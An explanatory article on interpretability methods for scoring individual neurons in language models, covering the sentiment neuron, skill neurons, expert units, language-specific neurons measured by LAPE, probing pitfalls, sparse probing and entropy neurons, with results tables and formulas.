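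Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Researchers mostly rank the neurons in the feed-forward parts. Each of these neurons outputs one number per token, so a 200-token text produces 200 activations per neuron.

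Researchers can treat every token as a separate input, or reduce each text to the neuron's highest, average or last activation. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for the word "not" and 0 for everything else. Its highest activation shows whether a text contains "not", but its average is close to 0 in long texts, and its last activation is almost always 0.

The smallest version of Llama 2, Meta's family of language models, has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons, and the largest has 2.29 million (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Language-Specific Neurons*). That is usually too many to remove one at a time, so researchers first score the neurons from recorded activations, then remove or change the top-ranked ones in groups.

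### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single neuron in a language model comes from a network built before transformers became widespread. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The neurons update with every byte, so their final activations summarise the whole text. A simple classifier using all 4,096 final activations labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.88% accuracy, and a threshold on one neuron's activation reached 92.30%.

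Radford and colleagues concluded that this neuron held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. They also fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at −1, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested that conclusion on four sets of reviews. They trained the classifier on all the neurons, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone.

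| Neurons given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The other neurons evidently contain nearly all the information that the sentiment neuron contains. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these sets classified the Stanford reviews better than the sentiment neuron did. Only about 2% of such sets would include the sentiment neuron. This result refutes the claim that the information is almost entirely in one neuron, although it is unsurprising that 100 neurons can classify better than one.

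Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, but left the language model unchanged. This tested whether the neuron's information was redundant, not whether the model used the neuron to generate text, so the result does not refute the steering experiment.

They also found a weakness in relying on final activations. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford review cut the accuracy of the classifier with all 4,096 neurons from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used each neuron's average activation over the review was slightly less accurate on the original texts, at 88.03%, but the extra word did not reduce its accuracy.

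### Skill neurons

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) ranked neurons by how well each one predicts a task label. They studied RoBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They adapted it to each task by prompt tuning, training 127 vectors added to the start of the input while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They then measured each neuron's activation at these added positions, which avoids having to combine activations from different words.

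For one neuron and one added position, the score takes three steps:

baseline = mean activation over the training texts

accuracy = share of held-out texts where "activation above baseline" matches "label is positive"

predictivity = the larger of accuracy and 1 − accuracy

The last step accounts for neurons that respond to the negative class, so an accuracy of 10% becomes a predictivity of 90%. Wang and colleagues take each neuron's predictivity at its best position and average it over five rounds of prompt tuning. They split tasks with three labels into two yes-or-no questions and combine the best neuron for each.

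| Task | Whole model, tuned prompt | Best neuron, tuned prompt | Best neuron, random prompt | Best neuron, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.8% | 91.6% | 78.1% | 52.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.6% | 92.0% | 76.7% | 58.0% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 85.7% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 54.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI, three labels) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 32.2% |
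| Sentiment of tweets (three labels) | 70.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% | 48.3% |

Wang and colleagues describe the best neurons as comparable to the whole model on every task, but on tweets these neurons score 14 points below it. On the yes-or-no tasks, comparison with an untrained model shows that little of the score comes from picking the luckiest of many neurons. The results with random prompts suggest that the useful neurons existed before prompt tuning.

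A neuron can predict the label as accurately as the whole model without contributing much to the model's answer. Prompt tuning makes the model compute the label, and a neuron in a late layer might only copy a result from earlier layers. To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to neuron activations, starting with the most predictive neurons. The model's accuracy fell much faster than when they added noise to neurons in random order.

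The ranking covered the whole model, so the comparison with random neurons could partly reflect differences between layers. In a more convincing comparison, disturbing the best neurons for film reviews damaged performance on tweets more than disturbing the best neurons for unrelated tasks did. Skill neurons for different tasks are all highly predictive of something, so this difference suggests that what the neurons encode matters.

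Wang and colleagues also repeated the test with the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues. Disturbing the neurons with the highest index did no more damage than disturbing random ones, whereas predictivity identified more important neurons on every task. The choice of score can therefore affect whether selective neurons seem to matter. The index may have failed partly because RoBERTa's activation function, GELU, can produce negative activations, which make the index unreliable.

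They also tested keeping only the top 2% of neurons active in each of nine of the model's twelve layers, with the rest fixed at their baselines. This removed a third of the parameters and made the model about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI. But they tuned new prompts for the pruned model, which could have recovered some of the lost accuracy, and they did not report the same test with randomly chosen neurons.

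### Expert units

Predictivity requires a new round of prompt tuning for every task. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used a method that takes less compute and works for any concept with example sentences. They collected 1,641 concepts, each a particular sense of a word. For each one, they gathered 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain the concept and 100 to 1,000 that do not. They took a neuron's highest activation over all tokens in each sentence, then scored the neuron by average precision. Each concept is far more common in its set of sentences than in ordinary text, which makes high scores easier to reach.

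They call the top-ranked neurons for a concept its expert units. They searched four kinds of layer in each transformer block, so the units include more than feed-forward neurons. In a large version of RoBERTa with 221,184 units, the median concept had only seven units with an average precision of at least 0.95. Concepts were much harder to detect when the negative sentences contained the same word in another sense, such as "lead" the metal and "lead" in a race.

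Suau and colleagues also report that models with more concepts above a high threshold do better on standard language tests, with an average squared correlation of 0.833. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because at most five models had results for each test, and the researchers chose the threshold that maximized the correlation.

A stronger test is whether expert units can change what a model writes. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) fixed the top k units for a concept, at every step of writing, at

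new activation = the unit's mean over sentences that contain the concept

They fixed units for "bird" in GPT-2 Large, which has 414,720 units, and prompted it with "Once upon a time". With 60 units fixed, the story mentioned house sparrows. With 200, the output degenerated into repetitions of the word "bird". Fixing more units strengthens the concept but eventually destroys the grammar.

The same method can change the balance between "he" and "she". Across 1,037 sentence openings about people's occupations, making the two pronouns equally likely required fixing a median of about 15 units for "woman" or four for "man". Openings with a stronger initial bias generally needed more units.

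Suau and colleagues tested the ranking by comparing the top 30 units with later groups of 30 and with random groups. The test was narrow, using only two sentence openings. The top 30 for "man" gave the highest probability of "he" after "The nurse said that", and the top 30 for "woman" gave the highest probability of "she" after "The doctor said that". The effect generally weakened further down the ranking, but in each case one lower group had a stronger effect than the groups next to it.

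Setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept from the model's writing. A few units are enough to introduce a concept, but the model can express it without them, probably because other units carry the same information. The sentiment neuron showed a similar pattern. An experimenter who tested either ranking only by ablation could wrongly conclude that the neurons have no influence.

### Language activation probability entropy

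Tang and colleagues developed a score for finding neurons that respond to particular languages. Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, is a category entropy with languages as the categories. For each language k, they compute

pₖ = share of tokens in language k for which the neuron's activation is above zero

qₖ = pₖ / (sum of the neuron's p over all languages)

LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ log₂ qₖ

If a neuron fires for 40% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of four other languages, the five rates add up to 0.44. French has a share of 0.40/0.44, or 0.909, and each other language has 0.023, which gives an entropy of 0.62 bits. A neuron that fired equally often in all five languages would have shares of 0.2 and the maximum entropy, 2.32 bits. The table compares these two neurons with two others, assuming equal amounts of text in each language.

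| Firing rates in five languages | LAPE | Activation entropy, two bins | Mutual information with the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and four times 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| five times 0.40 | 2.32 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.004 and four times 0.0001 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| 0.60, 0.60 and three times 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The neuron in the third row fires a hundred times less often than the one in the first, but has the same LAPE because LAPE depends only on the proportions. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and keep only those whose firing rate in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates. In the largest Llama 2 model this threshold is 0.515, so even the neuron in the first row would be excluded.

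The filter keeps only neurons that are on for most of the text in some language. It would discard a neuron that fired only for French verb endings, on 5% of French tokens and nowhere else, even though that neuron would have a LAPE of zero. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the method depends heavily on its thresholds. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries cut-offs from the lowest 1% to the lowest 5%, which in the largest Llama 2 model is about 23,000 to 115,000 neurons before the filter.

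LAPE also depends on which languages the researcher includes. Suppose the first neuron in the table responds to Spanish, and the researcher adds Portuguese, for which the neuron also fires 40% of the time. Its LAPE rises from 0.62 to 1.32 bits.

### What language neurons do

Tang and colleagues computed LAPE from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, then set the selected neurons to zero. In Llama 2, this mainly worsened predictions of text in the language the neurons were selected for. They also had the largest Llama 2 model answer translated questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the lowest grade after they set another language's neurons to zero.

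| Language of the question | No neurons off | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Most damaging other language off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

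Switching off a language's own neurons always did the most damage. But Spanish neurons mattered almost as much for French as French neurons did, so "language-specific" is too strong for this pair. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that the selection rule allows this, because a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its LAPE is low enough.

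The comparison with random neurons is less informative. In the largest Llama 2 model, the second layer contains about 7,000 of the roughly 23,000 language neurons, while each layer from the fifth to the 47th contains about 100. Random neurons come mostly from other layers, where removing any neurons may do less damage. The neurons of other languages are a better control because they have similarly low LAPE and also pass the filter.

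Some of the language-specific damage follows from how the method selects neurons. If a neuron is usually on for French and off for Chinese, setting it to zero changes its value much more on French text. Fixing each neuron at its mean for French instead would test whether the model uses the neuron's variation from one French word to the next.

It is also unclear whether the neurons represent languages or their writing systems. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. When they switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, one answer mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English, so the model could still write some Chinese. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues for writing systems in its title. But script cannot be the whole explanation, because French, Vietnamese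 and Indonesian all use the Latin alphabet, and switching off each one's neurons did the most damage to that language.

Researchers can also use language neurons to steer which language a model replies in. Llama 2 often replied in the wrong language, usually English. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons for the desired language to their averages in that language, the share of replies in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian, from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese and from 73% to 90% for French. Answer quality improved slightly in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese.

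*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) compares the neurons that LAPE selects with a much looser set of all neurons whose activations stay above zero throughout the sentences of a language. Many neurons in the looser set are active for several languages. The comparison helps distinguish the effect of amplifying language-specific neurons from that of amplifying neurons that are merely active.

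### When a ranking reflects the classifier

Many studies rank neurons with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as tense from a model's activations. They then test the ranking by giving the same probe only the top-ranked neurons and measuring its accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) objects that this measures the quality of the probe as well as the ranking.

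They tested this on multilingual BERT, a transformer that represents each word as 768 numbers in every layer. They treated these numbers as the neurons, although they are the values passed between layers, not the feed-forward neurons of the other studies. They compared three rankings:

- The linear ranking uses the size of the weights in a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations.
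- The "Probeless" ranking needs no probe. It computes each neuron's mean activation for every value of the property, then adds up the absolute differences between the means.

Antverg and Belinkov then tested each probe with the other rankings, random rankings and reversed rankings, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own ranking in the right order. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate, but it was also better at learning random labels attached to words, so part of its success came from memorising words. A probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't establish that its ranking is good.

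Their other objection is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. To test this, they changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at which word the model then predicted. Setting neurons to zero was uninformative. In the second layer, they could usually remove about 400 of the 768 without affecting the output. They had more success by moving each selected neuron towards another value of the property:

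new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the new value − mean for the old value)

Here α is larger for higher-ranked neurons. A change succeeds if it alters only the property, for example by turning "makes" into "made" rather than "prepared". With 50 second-layer neurons from the Probeless ranking, this method successfully changed the gender of Spanish words in 37% of predictions. Setting the same number of neurons to zero succeeded in none.

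The Probeless ranking was mediocre in the tests with probes but usually the best at changing the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it favours neurons the model uses. However, the output test gives Probeless an advantage, because it ranks neurons by the difference between each neuron's means, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference. Its top 50 neurons therefore receive an unusually large push. It would be fairer to compare the rankings using pushes of equal total size. The general objection still holds, because the best ranking for a probe is often not the best for changing the output.

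### Features spread over several neurons

All these rankings assume that single neurons are worth scoring. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with sparse probing, which limits a linear probe to k neurons. If a probe with one neuron works as well as a probe with many, the feature has something close to its own neuron, but if accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the feature is spread over several neurons.

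*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* studied more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people. For each feature, the study first narrowed the search to the neurons whose mean activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. It then selected the best k neurons, trained a probe on them and measured the probe's F1-score on new text.

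In early layers, many neurons were polysemantic, and the models appeared to represent a phrase such as "social security" by a combination of them. Suppose the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and each of three neurons fires for it and also for 1% of other tokens, independently of one another. The chance that the phrase is present is only 0.1% when a given neuron fires, but 91% when all three do. A ranking of single neurons would place all three low, although together they detect the phrase well.

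Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to broader features, such as whether a text is Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average. As models grew, some features gained their own neuron, while others split into narrower features or did not change.

Even a successful probe with one neuron can be misleading. If the examples are politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well. Replacing the random words with other people's names removes this problem, but a neuron that responds to any political topic may still score well. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French text as a whole. Gurnee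 and colleagues think current methods cannot prove that a neuron responds to only one feature.

One response is to score the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features from a large set, with only a few active at once. Ideally, it would turn the three neurons for "social security" into one feature that fires only for that phrase. The LAPE formula works on these features unchanged, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* applies it to both neurons and features. Features with a lower LAPE are not necessarily better, because a feature that almost never fires can also score low. A fair comparison would remove neurons or features, changing the layer's activations by the same total amount in each case, then measure how much the model's performance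 drops in the intended language and in every other language.

### Why "entropy neurons" are different

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and other researchers named entropy neurons for their effect on a model's output entropy, not for their own activation entropy or category entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons work.

A transformer's last layer produces a vector, and the output matrix turns this vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To find entropy neurons, researchers look at a neuron's outgoing weights w and each token's row uₜ in the output matrix:

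LogitVar = variance over all tokens t of (uₜ · w) / (|uₜ| |w|)

A low value means the neuron changes all logits by similar amounts. This should have little direct effect on the output, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, a few such neurons had unusually large outgoing weights even though training penalises large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues suspected that they affect the output indirectly.

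An entropy neuron acts indirectly through layer normalisation, which rescales the final vector to a standard size before it reaches the output matrix. Suppose the vector has a length of 10 and the neuron adds 17.3 in a perpendicular direction that the output matrix ignores. The length doubles to 20, so after rescaling the rest of the vector is half the size it would have been without the neuron. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0. The probability of the top token falls from 87% to 67% and the output entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

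In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix maps about a dozen of the vector's 768 directions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed six entropy neurons at their mean activations, first with normal rescaling and then with the rescaling factor held constant. Holding it constant removed much of the neurons' effect on the loss, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When a text repeats itself, these neurons lower the probability the model assigns to the repetition continuing, which limits the loss if it stops.

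*Context Copying Modulation* tests whether entropy neurons also make a model less likely to copy false statements from its prompt. It gives models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and records whether the answer comes from the prompt ("Italy"), from training ("France") or from neither. In the model Phi-1.5, fixing 12 entropy neurons at their mean activations changed the source of the answer more often than fixing nearly all of 100 random sets of neurons did.

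However, the changes were small. Of the answers that had come from neither source, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Of the answers that had come from training, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Entropy neurons therefore seem to reduce copying from the prompt slightly, mostly when the model was not giving the answer it had learned in training. Their overall effect was less exceptional in two of the other models, where it was larger than that of about 91% of random sets (Mistral-7B) and 92.5% (Pythia-1.4B).
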